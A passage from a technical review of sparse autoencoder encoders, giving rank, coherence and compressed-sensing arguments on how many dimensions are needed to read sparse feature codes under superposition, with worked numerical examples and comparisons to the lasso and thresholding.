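This is 1 when j = i, zero when j is one of the two neighbours of point i, and negative for every other j. If only feature i is active, at strength a, its reading is a and every other reading is zero or less. A ReLU encoder without biases therefore returns the code exactly, for any N and any strength.

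In the plane of the circle, w_i corresponds to a straight line through the two neighbours of point i, which cuts that point off from the rest. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) uses the same picture of half-planes and points on a circle to study sign patterns. One consequence is that a matrix with positive entries on the diagonal and negative entries elsewhere can have rank 3 at any size, but no lower rank once it has four or more rows. The third coordinate is needed because the line does not pass through the centre of the circle. A bias could supply this offset if every feature had the same strength. When strengths vary, the offset must grow in proportion to a, and a coordinate that every feature contributes to provides an offset that scales this way.

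Squeezing many features into three dimensions makes the encoder very sensitive to noise. For N = 100, each w_i has a length of about 1,000, so an error of 0.001 in the activation can change a reading by 1. More dimensions remove this problem. Take any set of unit vectors u_i whose inner products with one another are at most 0.2. The number of such vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. Set

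d_i = (u_i, 1)/√2 and w_i = √2 (u_i, −0.2)/0.8.

The same calculation shows that the encoder is exact for one active feature. Its weights now have length 1.8, and the restricted isometry constant δ_2 is at most 0.6, which is low enough for basis pursuit to succeed as well. Every condition of the theorem except K ≥ 2 can hold here, so the theorem would be false without that condition.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result for trained SAEs. When nearly every code has a single active feature and no two feature directions have a positive inner product, the SAE that minimizes the loss fully recovers the features, and its encoder is the transposed dictionary. At most 2M directions in M dimensions can satisfy the inner-product condition. The lifted directions violate it because they all point roughly the same way, but their encoder weights do not have to point in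 the same directions as the features, so N has no such limit.

### Features that never occur together

The step that adds two codes applies only to pairs of features that can be active at once. If features i and j never occur together, G_ij can stay negative. This matters for sets of mutually exclusive features, such as those for the language of a text.

If a model's features fall into groups with at most one active feature each, and each group has three dimensions to itself, the circle construction works separately in every group. A model with 4,096 dimensions has room for 1,365 such groups, so a single-layer encoder would exactly recover codes with 1,365 active features, however many features each group contained. Having many active features and heavy superposition is therefore not enough to prevent exact recovery.

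The theorem rules out this arrangement by allowing every support, but a much weaker assumption would do. If there are M + 1 features and any two of them can occur together, the proof works on just the part of G for those features, which would have to be an identity matrix with rank M + 1. In a 4,096-dimensional model, 4,097 such features are enough. A language model with far more features than dimensions probably has such a set, because most topics can come up alongside most others, but nobody has a list of the model's true features to check.

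### What restricted isometry contributes

The proof does not use restricted isometry. The contradiction arises for every dictionary with N > M, including one in which two features share the same direction. No method could tell those two features apart, so the failure would not be specific to the encoder. Restricted isometry rules out this kind of failure and guarantees that per-input inference could succeed, which makes the encoder's error an amortization gap.

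*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which two on-or-off features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is s_1 − s_2. When only one feature is on, ReLU recovers both values correctly. When both are on, they cancel and both outputs are zero. This failure resembles the one in the theorem, but no encoder of any kind could avoid it, because the activation is also zero when both features are off.

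For the codes to be unique, the property has to hold at sparsity level 2K, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain. The theorem's statement gives neither this level nor a value for the constant, and satisfying the inequality K log(N/K) ≤ M does not guarantee uniqueness. In the theorem paper's illustration, N = 3, M = 2 and K = 2, so the left-hand side is 0.81, which is below 2. Yet uniqueness for all signed codes would need three dimensions, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Non-negative strengths can make the codes unique in such a small case, as they do for the three directions at 120 degrees, but this depends on the directions.

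The theorem requires M < N. If there are no more features than dimensions and the feature directions are linearly independent, W can be the pseudo-inverse of D. Then G is the identity, and the encoder is exact for every non-negative code, sparse or not.

### Positive and negative strengths

ReLU never returns a negative number, so O'Neill and colleagues ask the encoder to recover only the absolute values |s_i|. They justify this by noting that reversing both a feature's direction and the sign of its strengths leaves every activation unchanged. But the choice of direction is made once per feature and applies to all inputs, so once D is fixed, the sign of a strength on a particular input carries information.

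Requiring the encoder to output absolute values also makes the task impossible for a simpler reason than the theorem's. If feature i is active alone at strength a, its reading is a·G_ii, and at strength −a it is −a·G_ii. These can't both be positive, so ReLU returns zero for at least one, but the correct output is |a| for both. This happens even with one feature in one dimension, where there is no interference. The printed proof does not rely on this problem, because it fixes one sign for each feature. The theorem's substantive result is therefore the non-negative case. The same paper's synthetic experiments draw strengths from a normal distribution, so about half are negative, and both the sign problem and interference affect the ReLU encoder.

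Because an SAE's feature values cannot be negative, it needs separate features for the two ends of a concept, such as male and female, or it loses one of them. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes keeping the K readings with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. This solves the sign problem, but the encoder still has interference.

### Biases, JumpReLU and TopK

Few researchers now train plain ReLU encoders without biases. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) names JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of inputs. O'Neill and colleagues state without proof that their theorem extends to encoders with biases, and leave TopK and JumpReLU to later work. The argument below, which is not in their paper, covers all of these encoders.

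The threshold functions differ in which readings they keep. None of them alters a reading that it keeps, once the bias b_i includes any constant shift. If feature i is active, the encoder must keep its reading and therefore returns

f_i = w_i · x + b_i = Σ_j G_ij s_j + b_i.

For a fixed support that contains feature i and at least one other feature, exact recovery requires the right-hand side to equal s_i as the strengths vary over a continuous range. Both sides are linear in the strengths apart from the constant, so their coefficients and constant terms must match. This gives G_ii = 1, b_i = 0 and G_ij = 0 for every other feature j in the support. Repeating this for all supports with two or more features makes G the identity matrix, whose rank is again too high.

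The argument does not depend on how the encoder chooses which features to keep. Even an encoder given the correct support for every input would get some strengths wrong, because each feature has only one set of weights. The argument therefore also applies to AbsTopK and gated SAEs. It does require a continuous range of strengths, because if every active feature had a strength of exactly one, the support would determine the code.

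The encoder still fails if it only has to return each strength up to a fixed scale for that feature. G would then need non-zero numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and such a matrix also has rank N. Replacing the threshold with a more complicated function of the reading would not help either. If G_ij is not zero, a change in s_j can offset a small increase in s_i and leave the reading of feature i unchanged. Two codes then have different strengths for feature i but the same reading, so no function of that reading can return both strengths.

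The proof by Vafaii and colleagues about exact probabilities assumes noise but does not require superposition, whereas the rank argument requires superposition (N > M) but holds without noise.

### How large and how frequent the errors are

The theorem does not establish the size of the error, which can be very small. For example, 4,097 feature directions in 4,096 dimensions can be arranged so that any two have an inner product of −1/4,096, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the three vectors at 120 degrees. With W = Dᵀ and 100 features active at strength 1, every active feature has a reading of 1 − 99/4,096, or about 0.976. Every inactive feature has a reading of about −0.024, which ReLU sets to zero. The encoder finds the right support but underestimates each strength by about 2.4%. Restricted isometry holds for codes this sparse, with δ_200 at about 0.05, so the theorem applies here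 as well as in the plane, where the encoder misses a feature entirely. The smallest error an encoder can guarantee across all codes depends on N, M and K, and bounding it requires a different kind of argument.

O'Neill and colleagues describe their result as a worst-case statement, in which a single pass "will inevitably fail for some codes". They contrast it with earlier positive results for shallow autoencoders, which assume randomly drawn codes and accept approximate or highly probable success. If exact strengths are required, failure is much more common than "some codes" suggests. When a support contains feature i and another feature that interferes with it, the encoder recovers feature i's strength correctly only if the strengths satisfy one particular linear equation. With two active features, the codes that satisfy it lie on a single line in the plane of possible strengths. If strengths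 vary continuously, the encoder therefore gets nearly every code with that support at least slightly wrong, although the error may be much smaller for typical codes than for the worst code.

The average loss also depends on how often interfering features are active together. In the one-dimensional example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where each feature is on with probability p, ReLU leaves a share p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained. That is about 1% for features that are on 1% of the time, and a third for features that are on a quarter of the time. The sparse codes behind real activations may also break the theorem's assumptions, for example because some features never occur together. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) cites the theorem for the cautious claim that the gap "can be nonzero even when better sparse codes exist",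 and the theorem implies nothing stronger for an SAE trained on real activations.

The proof depends on the exact value of each active reading, so it does not rule out finding the right support. If the encoder only has to keep active readings above a threshold and inactive ones below it, the off-diagonal entries of G can be nonzero, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, TopK finds every two-feature support. ReLU and JumpReLU do not, but their failure comes from the arrangement of those three directions, not from the theorem.

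## How many dimensions are needed to read every sparse code?

A single-layer encoder that returns every strength exactly needs as many dimensions as there are features, because the matrix of readings, G = WD, must then be the identity. If each reading only has to be close to the true strength, or on the correct side of a threshold, the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, M. However, M still has to grow roughly with K², where K is the number of active features, whereas per-input inference needs M to grow only in proportion to K, up to a logarithmic factor. The bounds below are uniform, meaning that an encoder fails if it misreads even one K-sparse code.

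### One threshold for every support

Suppose first that the encoder reads each feature along its own direction, so that w_i = d_i. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different directions. An active feature can therefore change another feature's reading by at most μ times its own strength. Let a be the smallest and c the largest strength that an active feature ever has. An inactive feature suffers interference from K active features, so its reading is at most Kμc. An active feature suffers interference from the other K − 1, so its reading is at least a − (K − 1)μc. One threshold separates the two groups whenever

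a/c > (2K − 1)μ.

With μ = 0.02 and K = 10, the right-hand side is 0.38. If strengths run from 0.4 to 1, inactive readings are at most 0.2 and active readings at least 0.22, so a threshold of 0.21 finds every support.

ReLU and JumpReLU use the same threshold for every input, so a and c have to cover all inputs. TopK needs the condition to hold only within each activation. Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst analyse this version, which keeps the K largest readings, in *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries*. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) gives a slightly stricter condition, with 2K in place of 2K − 1.

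The condition is conservative because it uses the largest overlap for every pair of features. If "Christmas" and "December" have an overlap of 0.4 and all other overlaps are 0.01, then μ = 0.4 and the condition fails at K = 2. Rauhut and colleagues replace Kμ with the largest total overlap that any one feature has with K others, and (K − 1)μ with the same quantity for K − 1 others. In this example, their condition holds up to K = 11 for equal strengths. It is still sufficient but not necessary. The three vectors at 120 degrees fail it at K = 2, but TopK finds every two-feature support there.

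### How small the coherence can be

When there are more features than dimensions, the coherence cannot be arbitrarily small. The matrix DᵀD has N ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to N, and at most M of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it at least N²/M. That sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the N diagonal entries leaves at least N(N − M)/M to spread over N(N − 1) overlaps, and the largest overlap is at least as large as their root mean square:

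μ ≥ √((N − M) / (M(N − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. When N is much larger than M, the right-hand side is close to 1/√M.

For M = 4,096 and a million features, μ is at least 0.0156. Even if all active features have the same strength, the threshold condition then requires 2K − 1 < 64.1, so recovery is guaranteed only up to K = 32. At K = 32, the weakest active feature must be at least 98% as strong as the strongest. At K = 10, it must be at least 30% as strong.

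These figures assume a dictionary with the lowest coherence that the Welch bound allows. Random directions do worse, because the guarantee depends on the least orthogonal of 500 billion pairs. By the standard calculation for random directions, which Garg and colleagues use, the coherence in this example should be below about 0.12. At 0.12, the guarantee holds only up to K = 4.

Basis pursuit has the same limit if coherence is all we know about the dictionary. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives (2K − 1)μ < 1 as a sufficient condition for it to recover every K-sparse code. The same condition is sufficient for orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time and uses the updated residual to choose the next. Neither method needs the strengths to be similar, but the limit on K is still of order √M. Proofs based on restricted isometry show that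 basis pursuit with suitable dictionaries allows K to grow almost in proportion to M, so its √M limit comes from the coherence-based proof.

Most of this limit does apply to thresholding. Rauhut and colleagues cite a result that, for Gaussian random directions, thresholding fails on some sparse code unless M is quadratic in K. The result does not settle whether an encoder with better weights, or a dictionary designed to suit the encoder, could need fewer dimensions.

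*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the Welch bound itself holds for any weights W. The proof scales each row so that a feature's response to itself is one. G then has trace N and rank at most M, which again forces its squared entries to add up to at least N²/M. So some feature interferes with another by at least the Welch value, relative to the second feature's own response. One such pair does little harm, because a code with small overlaps is misread only when many features interfere with the same reading in the same direction.

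### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues (COLT 2026) settle how M must grow when both the dictionary and the encoder are free to choose. Of the two claims that they separate, linear representation is simply x = Ds. Linear accessibility requires one weighted sum per feature that reads its strength back, so there must be weights w_i with

|w_i · x − s_i| < ε

for every feature i and every K-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1.

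The two claims matter for different uses. If a feature has a direction, researchers can steer the model by adding that direction to the activations, which changes the feature's strength. Reading a feature with a linear probe, or with one neuron of the next layer, requires accessibility. Elhage and colleagues inferred accessibility from the fact that such a neuron can select a feature by its direction, but this works only if the interference is small.

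A network could also store features that no single linear map can read accurately, and use them over several layers. Vompa points to a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can perform learned iterative thresholding. The proof doesn't show that trained models do this, but an SAE encoder would misread such features even if the model used them successfully.

Garg and colleagues call recovery by weighted sums alone "linear compressed sensing" and prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the M it needs.

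### The upper bound

The upper bound uses the encoder from the coherence argument, with w_i = d_i. If all overlaps are below ε/K, then K active features with strengths of at most one change any reading by less than ε. Random directions, with every entry equal to 1/√M or −1/√M, achieve such overlaps with high probability when M is of order

K² log N / ε².

For fixed K and ε, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with M. With M = 4,096 and ε = 1/2, the proof allows e^64 features for K = 2 and about nine million for K = 4. For K = 8 it allows only about 55, so giving each feature its own dimension works better, since that allows 4,096. Linear reading is compatible with the exponential capacity behind the idea of superposition, but at the width of a real model this proof guarantees that capacity only when very few features are active at once.

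### The lower bound for any weights

The lower bound states that, for fixed ε, every linear encoder that meets the accuracy requirement needs M of order at least

(K² / log K) · log(N/K).

A proof that some feature directions must overlap would cover only encoders whose weights equal those directions (w_i = d_i). With other weights, the directions can nearly coincide while every reading stays accurate. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the matrix G, whose entry G_ij is the response of reading i to feature j.

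Accuracy restricts G in two ways. When only feature i is active, at strength one, its reading must be within ε of one, so G_ii is at least 1 − ε. When K other features are active at strength one, the reading of feature i must be within ε of zero, so the sum of any K off-diagonal entries in a row must be less than ε in absolute value. The plan is to show that if M is too small, some row violates the second restriction.

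It is enough to find a row with 2K off-diagonal entries larger than ε/K in absolute value. At least K of these entries have the same sign, so activating the K corresponding features at strength one gives a total interference above ε.

The proof finds such a row with a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon about matrices close to the identity. If an n × n matrix has ones on its diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order

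log n / (η² log(1/η)),

provided that η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Setting η = ε/K produces the factor K²/log K. G has rank at most M. If M is below the bound, some off-diagonal entry must therefore exceed ε/K. One such entry is no contradiction, since a single feature is allowed to cause that much interference.

Garg and colleagues show that G has many large entries by applying the theorem to parts of it. They take any N/(4K + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns. The smaller matrix still has rank at most M, and the theorem depends on the matrix's size only through a logarithm, so the smaller matrix must also contain an entry above ε/K. Every group of N/(4K + 1) features therefore includes an interfering pair.

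We can now draw a graph with one point for each feature and a line between every two features that interfere by more than ε/K in either direction. Every group of N/(4K + 1) points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, which bounds the number of lines a graph with this property needs, there are at least 2KN lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of G. Since G has N rows, some row has at least 2K large entries, and at least half of these have the same sign.

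The proof works only if ε is larger than √5 · K^1.5/√N. For K = 100 and ε = 1/2, N must be more than 20 million features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* states the result more narrowly, for ε below 1/2, K of order log N, and sufficiently many features.

### Binary features, biases and activation functions

An SAE encoder applies a threshold and may not need to recover strengths accurately. The earlier circle construction works because ReLU removes large negative readings, which the accuracy requirement counts as errors. The lower bound for linear readings alone therefore leaves open whether clipping them could greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed.

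Theorem 12 of Garg and colleagues covers the case where each feature is either off or on at strength one, and the encoder only has to classify which. The reading of feature i must exceed a fixed threshold t_i exactly when the feature is active. For K < √N, the theorem gives the same lower bound as before, of order (K²/log K) log(N/K).

Its proof scales each row of G so that the diagonal entry is one. Since feature i must be detected when it is alone, t_i is below one. When M is small, some row again has K entries of the same sign, each now larger than 1/K in absolute value. If these entries are positive, the K features together raise an inactive feature's reading above one, and the encoder wrongly reports that feature as active.

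The printed proof omits the case of negative entries, but a small change covers it. If K − 1 features have negative entries larger than 1/(K − 1) in absolute value, activating them together with feature i pushes feature i's reading below zero. The threshold cannot be negative, because the reading is zero when nothing is active, so the encoder misses feature i. Clipping stops helping because negative entries, though harmless while feature i is off, lower its reading when it is on. The change affects only constants and works for K ≥ 4.

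Corollary 13 extends the theorem to encoders with a bias and an activation function that is increasing and acts on each reading separately. If the output is positive exactly when feature i is active, every active case must have a larger weighted sum w_i · x than every inactive case. A fixed threshold on w_i · x would then also separate them, so Theorem 12 applies. The argument covers ReLU and JumpReLU. It also covers codes with varying strengths, as long as a strength of one is allowed, because an encoder that works for all of those codes must work for the binary ones.

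### An explicit number of dimensions

These theorems are hard to apply to a particular model because they leave the constant unspecified. A simpler argument, which is not in the paper, gives an explicit bound for binary features. With the rows of G scaled as before, the K largest positive entries in row i must sum to at most t_i, so that feature i's reading stays at or below t_i when the feature is inactive. When the feature is active, its reading must stay above t_i even with the K − 1 most negative entries included, so the absolute values of those entries sum to less than 1 − t_i. Together, the two sums are less than one.

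When N is larger than K², this keeps the sum of squared off-diagonal entries in each row below (N − 1)/(K − 1)². A row comes close to that value when its interference is spread evenly over all the other features. The inequality behind the Welch bound, that the squared entries of G add up to at least N²/M, then gives

M > N / (1 + (N − 1)/(K − 1)²).

For very large N, this bound approaches (K − 1)², which lacks the factor log(N/K)/log K but has a known constant. With M = 4,096 and a million features, the bound rules out uniform support recovery for K ≥ 66. The coherence guarantee for equal strengths holds only up to K = 32, so the worst-case limit for an ideal dictionary of this size is somewhere from 32 to 65.

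Learned dictionaries have lower limits than random directions. Borobia and colleagues analysed 40 released matrices with 576 to 4,096 dimensions, 24 of them SAE decoders and the rest output matrices from the layers of a language model. For each, they computed a number of active features at which there is certain to be at least one feature that no fixed-threshold encoder can always read correctly. This number ranged from 13 to 45, and was 4 to 40 higher for random directions in the same dimensions.

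They also compared SAEs trained on a language model with SAEs trained identically on a randomly initialized copy of it. Only the SAEs from the trained model had clearly more interference than random directions, which suggests that the excess comes from what the model has learned and not from SAE training itself, though they compared only one such pair of models. The calculation also treats the columns of each matrix as the true feature directions, and a dictionary fails if even one feature is unreadable in one unfavourable combination.

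### Does the lower bound apply to TopK?

Corollary 13 does not cover TopK, whose threshold changes with the input. Vompa still uses the corollary to classify both TopK and ReLU SAEs as linear decoders, although the example of three vectors at 120 degrees shows that TopK and ReLU SAEs can differ.

The quadratic growth still holds for TopK, although neither paper contains the argument. Take two features i and l, and K − 1 others. TopK must rank i above l when the others are active with i, and l above i when the same others are active with l. The reading for i is higher than the reading for l exactly when the weighted sum of the activation with weights w_i − w_l exceeds the fixed number b_l − b_i. So TopK has to pass a fixed-threshold test for every pair of features.

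TopK's advantage is that it is unaffected by interference that shifts all readings equally. In the example with three vectors, all the interference is of this kind. Removing the common shift changes the rank of the matrix of readings by at most one, so it cannot greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. Part of the remaining interference has to stay within limits set by each pair of features, and the inequality behind the Welch bound applies again, giving an M of at least about K²/4 when N is much larger than K². The factor of four arises because the permitted range of interference has to be divided between the two features of each pair.

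### 920 dimensions against 20,000

For a million features (N) with 100 active (K), Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare about 920 dimensions for per-input inference with 20,000 for linear recovery. The second figure comes from the formula (K²/ln K) · ln(N/K) and is far more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model.

This figure, too, sets an unknown constant to one, and it applies the lower bound outside its range. The bound requires ε to exceed √5 · K^1.5/√N, which is 2.24 here, but an encoder that always returns zero has an error of at most one. Theorem 12 allows K = 100, since √N is 1,000. However, its proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of N/(4K + 1) features, about 2,500, and Alon's theorem would need groups of more than K² = 10,000.

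The explicit bound avoids this difficulty. In this example, an encoder with fixed thresholds needs at least 9,700 dimensions to find every support, and a TopK encoder needs at least about 2,400.

The random construction gives no useful upper limit here, because with its actual constants and ε = 1/2 it requires about 2.2 million dimensions, more than there are features. A designed dictionary can use just 211² = 44,521 dimensions, each labeled with a pair of remainders modulo the prime 211. Each polynomial p of degree at most two modulo 211 defines a direction that equals 1/√211 at the 211 positions (u, p(u)) and zero elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree for at most two values of u, so the overlap between their directions lies between 0 and 2/211. There are 211³ such polynomials, so the dictionary contains about 9.4 million directions.

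With 100 features active at strength one, an inactive feature has a reading of at most 200/211, or about 0.95, and an active feature has one of at least one. A threshold of 0.97 therefore recovers every support, and so does TopK.

| Recovery of every code, N = 1,000,000 and K = 100 | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Per-input inference, usual formula with the constant set to one | about 920 |
| Basis pursuit with Gaussian directions, large-size approximation | about 3,100 |
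| TopK, supports only: impossible below | about 2,400 |
| Fixed thresholds, supports only: impossible below | about 9,700 |
| Linear recovery, lower-bound formula with the constant set to one | 20,000 |
| Fixed thresholds or TopK, equal strengths: possible at | 44,521 |

The figure of 20,000 is therefore of the right order of magnitude, although no theorem gives it. The conclusion about a 4,096-dimensional model also holds for ReLU and JumpReLU. Its 4,096 dimensions are enough for basis pursuit to recover every code if the dictionary behaves like a Gaussian one, but too few for any encoder with fixed thresholds to find every support. For TopK, the bounds don't settle whether 4,096 dimensions are enough, because 4,096 lies between 2,400 and 44,521.

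The comparison also depends heavily on the guess for K. With 30 active features of equal strength, the coherence condition could hold at 4,096 dimensions if the dictionary came close enough to the Welch bound. The comparison depends just as heavily on requiring that even the least favourable code be read correctly. Vompa obtains a requirement of order K log N dimensions for a one-pass linear reading that only has to succeed with high probability.

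## How many dimensions are enough for typical codes?

The quadratic lower bound comes from codes in which the active features' contributions to one reading all have the same sign. Such codes are rare when feature directions are random. In typical codes, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the number of dimensions a threshold encoder needs grows in proportion to K log N.

### How large interference usually is

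Suppose the directions in the dictionary point at random, independently of one another, and the encoder reads each feature along its own direction (w_i = d_i). The overlap of two random unit vectors in M dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√M. Interference on feature i is a sum of such overlaps, each multiplied by the strength of another active feature. Variances of independent terms add up, so the variance of the interference is the sum of the other features' squared strengths, divided by M. For K features of strength one, the standard deviation is about

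√(K/M).

With K = 100 active features and M = 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.156. In the worst case, the 100 other active features are the ones whose directions overlap most with a given feature. Among a million features, this would produce interference of about 6.2, but it is one of about 10^442 possible supports.

The encoder reads all N features, so the largest interference matters more than the usual one. A sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian, and the largest of N Gaussian values is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The largest interference is therefore about

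√(2K ln N / M),

or 0.82 in the example. (At this size the formula is slightly too high, and 0.76 is closer.) Keeping it below a fixed error requires M of order K log N. The worst-case calculation adds up K overlaps of the same sign, which gives K² log N.

The number of features has little effect on the estimate, which rises only from 0.82 to 1.01 when the number goes from a million to a billion. *SynthSAEBench* relies on this when it uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions as a stand-in for about a billion features in 2,000 dimensions.

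Other dictionaries or weights cannot do much better on average. If each feature's response to itself is scaled to one, all supports are equally likely, and strengths are randomly plus or minus one, then the interference variance averaged over features is at least K/M − K/N, by the inequality behind the Welch bound. Random directions come very close to that minimum.

### When thresholding finds the whole support

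TopK finds the support if every active reading is higher than every inactive one. With strengths of one, the highest inactive reading is about √(2K ln(N − K)/M). The lowest active reading is about 1 − √(2K ln K/M), because only K readings compete to be the lowest. The two groups stay apart if

M > 2K (√ln(N − K) + √ln K)².

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal proved a condition of this kind in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) for what they call the maximum correlation estimator. It takes the inner product of the activation with every column of D and keeps the K largest in absolute value. Apart from the absolute values, this is a TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ, and their argument also covers ordinary TopK when the strengths are non-negative.

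Their theorem allows noise and unequal strengths. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the energy of Ds divided by the energy of the noise. The minimum-to-average ratio (MAR) is the squared strength of the weakest active feature divided by the average squared strength of the active features, so it equals one when all strengths are equal. For a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries, the estimator finds the exact support with probability approaching one, as N and K grow, if

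M > 8 · (1 + SNR)/(MAR · SNR) · K ln(N − K).

With a million features, 100 of them active at equal strength, and no noise, this comes to about 11,000 dimensions. *Ranked Sparse Signal Support Detection* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, states the condition with a sharper factor. With equal strengths and no noise, the sharper condition is the inequality derived above, which gives about 6,900 dimensions.

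Both theorems describe the limit of very large problems. By the Gaussian estimate for a problem of this size, a well-chosen threshold finds the exact support of about 83% of codes at 6,900 dimensions and fails on about one code in a thousand at 11,000. In the 2008 paper's simulations, with N = 100 and 1,000 trials per setting, success also dropped below about 99.5% at the point given by the formula with the factor 8.

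In the factor 1 + SNR, the 1 represents the noise and the SNR represents the other active features, whose effect the 2011 paper calls "intrinsic interference". Removing noise from the activations does not remove this interference. In the example, the condition requires 22,000 dimensions when signal and noise have equal energy, 12,000 when the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and 11,000 when there is no noise.

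### What lasso and exhaustive search need

Maximum likelihood, the best possible method here, tries every set of K columns and picks the set that accounts for most of the activation's energy. Without noise, K + 1 dimensions are enough for almost every code. (Uniqueness for every code, without exception, needs 2K.) The search is far too slow to run, but it sets a standard. With noise, Fletcher and colleagues prove that even this method fails if M is below

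2/(MAR · SNR) · K ln(N − K) + K − 1.

At a fixed noise level, the minimum number of dimensions needed by any method therefore also grows as K log N, and thresholding needs at most 4(1 + SNR) times that minimum. This factor is 8 when signal and noise are equally strong, but it keeps growing as the noise falls.

The lasso is the more practical comparison. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, showed that for random Gaussian directions the lasso finds the support with high probability when M is above 2K ln(N − K) + K + 1, and almost never when M is below. In simulations with 128 to 512 features, the success rate jumped close to this value of M. According to Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, orthogonal matching pursuit needs about the same number of dimensions.

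| Method, high SNR | Condition on M | Equal strengths (MAR = 1) | MAR = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, no noise | K + 1 | 101 | 101 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 2K ln(N − K) | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Lasso | 2K ln(N − K) + K + 1 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Thresholding, sharper factor | 2K(√ln(N − K) + √ln K)² / MAR | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| Thresholding, simple factor | 8K ln(N − K) / MAR | 11,000 | 110,000 |

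The lasso figure is higher than the 1,300 dimensions given earlier for basis pursuit on most codes because the earlier estimate assumed no noise. In this example, a 4,096-dimensional model has enough dimensions for the lasso but too few for thresholding, even when all strengths are equal.

### Weak features

At high SNR, according to the simple formula, thresholding needs at most 4/MAR times as many dimensions as the lasso. The factor of 4 is modest, and the sharper factor reduces it to about 2.5 here. Dividing by MAR can increase the number of dimensions much more. Both methods need M to grow at the same rate in K and N, so Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the lasso's main benefit is that it can find features much weaker than average.

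Interference depends on the total squared strength of the active features, and strong features dominate that total. If 99 features have strength 1 and one has strength 10, the strong feature doubles the interference variance on almost every other reading. At M = 4,096 and a threshold of 0.7, this raises the expected number of false positives from about 4 to about 750.

An iterative method finds the strong feature first and subtracts it, after which the remaining features interfere only with one another. The 2011 paper isolates this effect with a simple algorithm that goes through the features once, tests whether each is active, and subtracts the contribution of each one that passes before moving on. If it takes the features in order from strongest to weakest, 8K ln(N − K) dimensions are enough at high SNR, whatever the MAR. Subtraction alone therefore removes the dependence on MAR, without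 the lasso's joint optimization, but the algorithm needs the order in advance.

Wainwright's theorem for the lasso still requires the weakest feature's strength to be well above the level set by the noise and the penalty λ. But the required M does not depend on how far that strength is below the average.

Saligrama and Zhao (2008), in *Thresholded Basis Pursuit*, criticize the maximum-correlation bound with an example in which the active strengths are 1, 2, 3, ..., K. The bound then requires M of order K³ log N, which is more than the quadratic number of dimensions needed to read every code with equal strengths. For K = 100, the MAR is about 0.0003, and the simple formula gives 37 million dimensions for a million features.

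The formula is only a sufficient condition, but in this example the encoder does fail the all-or-nothing standard at M = 4,096. The interference has a standard deviation of 9.1, and limiting false positives to about four requires a threshold near 41. At that threshold, the encoder finds the 60 strongest features but misses roughly the 40 weakest.

### Vompa's bound for any single support

Vompa asks for approximate values of all N strengths, where the results above ask only for the support. The directions are independent and uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, the encoder is W = Dᵀ, and the support is fixed in advance. The strengths may follow any distribution between −1 and 1, provided that it does not depend on the dictionary. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if

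M ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

The proof bounds the probability that interference on one feature exceeds ε by 2 exp(−Mε²/2K), then sums this bound over all N features. Noise takes up part of the allowed error. For a fixed ε, the maximum noise level allowed in the theorem shrinks as 1/√log N.

If every active feature has strength one, an error below one half is enough to separate active from inactive features. The bound then becomes 8K ln(2N/δ), which has the same factor of 8 as the simple formula for thresholding. For a million features, 100 active and a failure probability of 1%, it gives about 15,300 dimensions. Estimating the strengths to within 0.1 requires about 382,000 dimensions. At M = 4,096, the theorem guarantees only that all readings are within 0.97 of the truth, which is hardly better than returning zero for every feature.

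Fixing the support keeps the bound on M from growing quadratically in K. To cover all supports at once, the same proof would have to add up failure probabilities over 10^442 supports. The logarithm in the bound would grow from 19 to about 1,040, and the required number of dimensions from 15,300 to about 830,000. The larger logarithm grows roughly in proportion to K, so the bound would be quadratic in K again.

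Averaging extends the theorem to the practical case of one dictionary and many codes. If each support fails with probability at most δ over the choice of dictionary, then a random dictionary fails on at most a fraction δ of supports on average. With δ = 0.0001, at most 1% of random dictionaries can fail on more than 1% of supports. Using this δ in the example raises the requirement only to about 19,000 dimensions.

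Vompa checked the Gaussian estimate of the failure rate by simulation, with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per combination. The estimate and the observed rate got closer as failures became rarer, down to 0.25%, the lowest rate the test could measure reliably. The results were similar when the entries of the directions were drawn from three different distributions. These tests support the estimate for random dictionaries, though at sizes far below a million features.

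### A worked case at 4,096 dimensions

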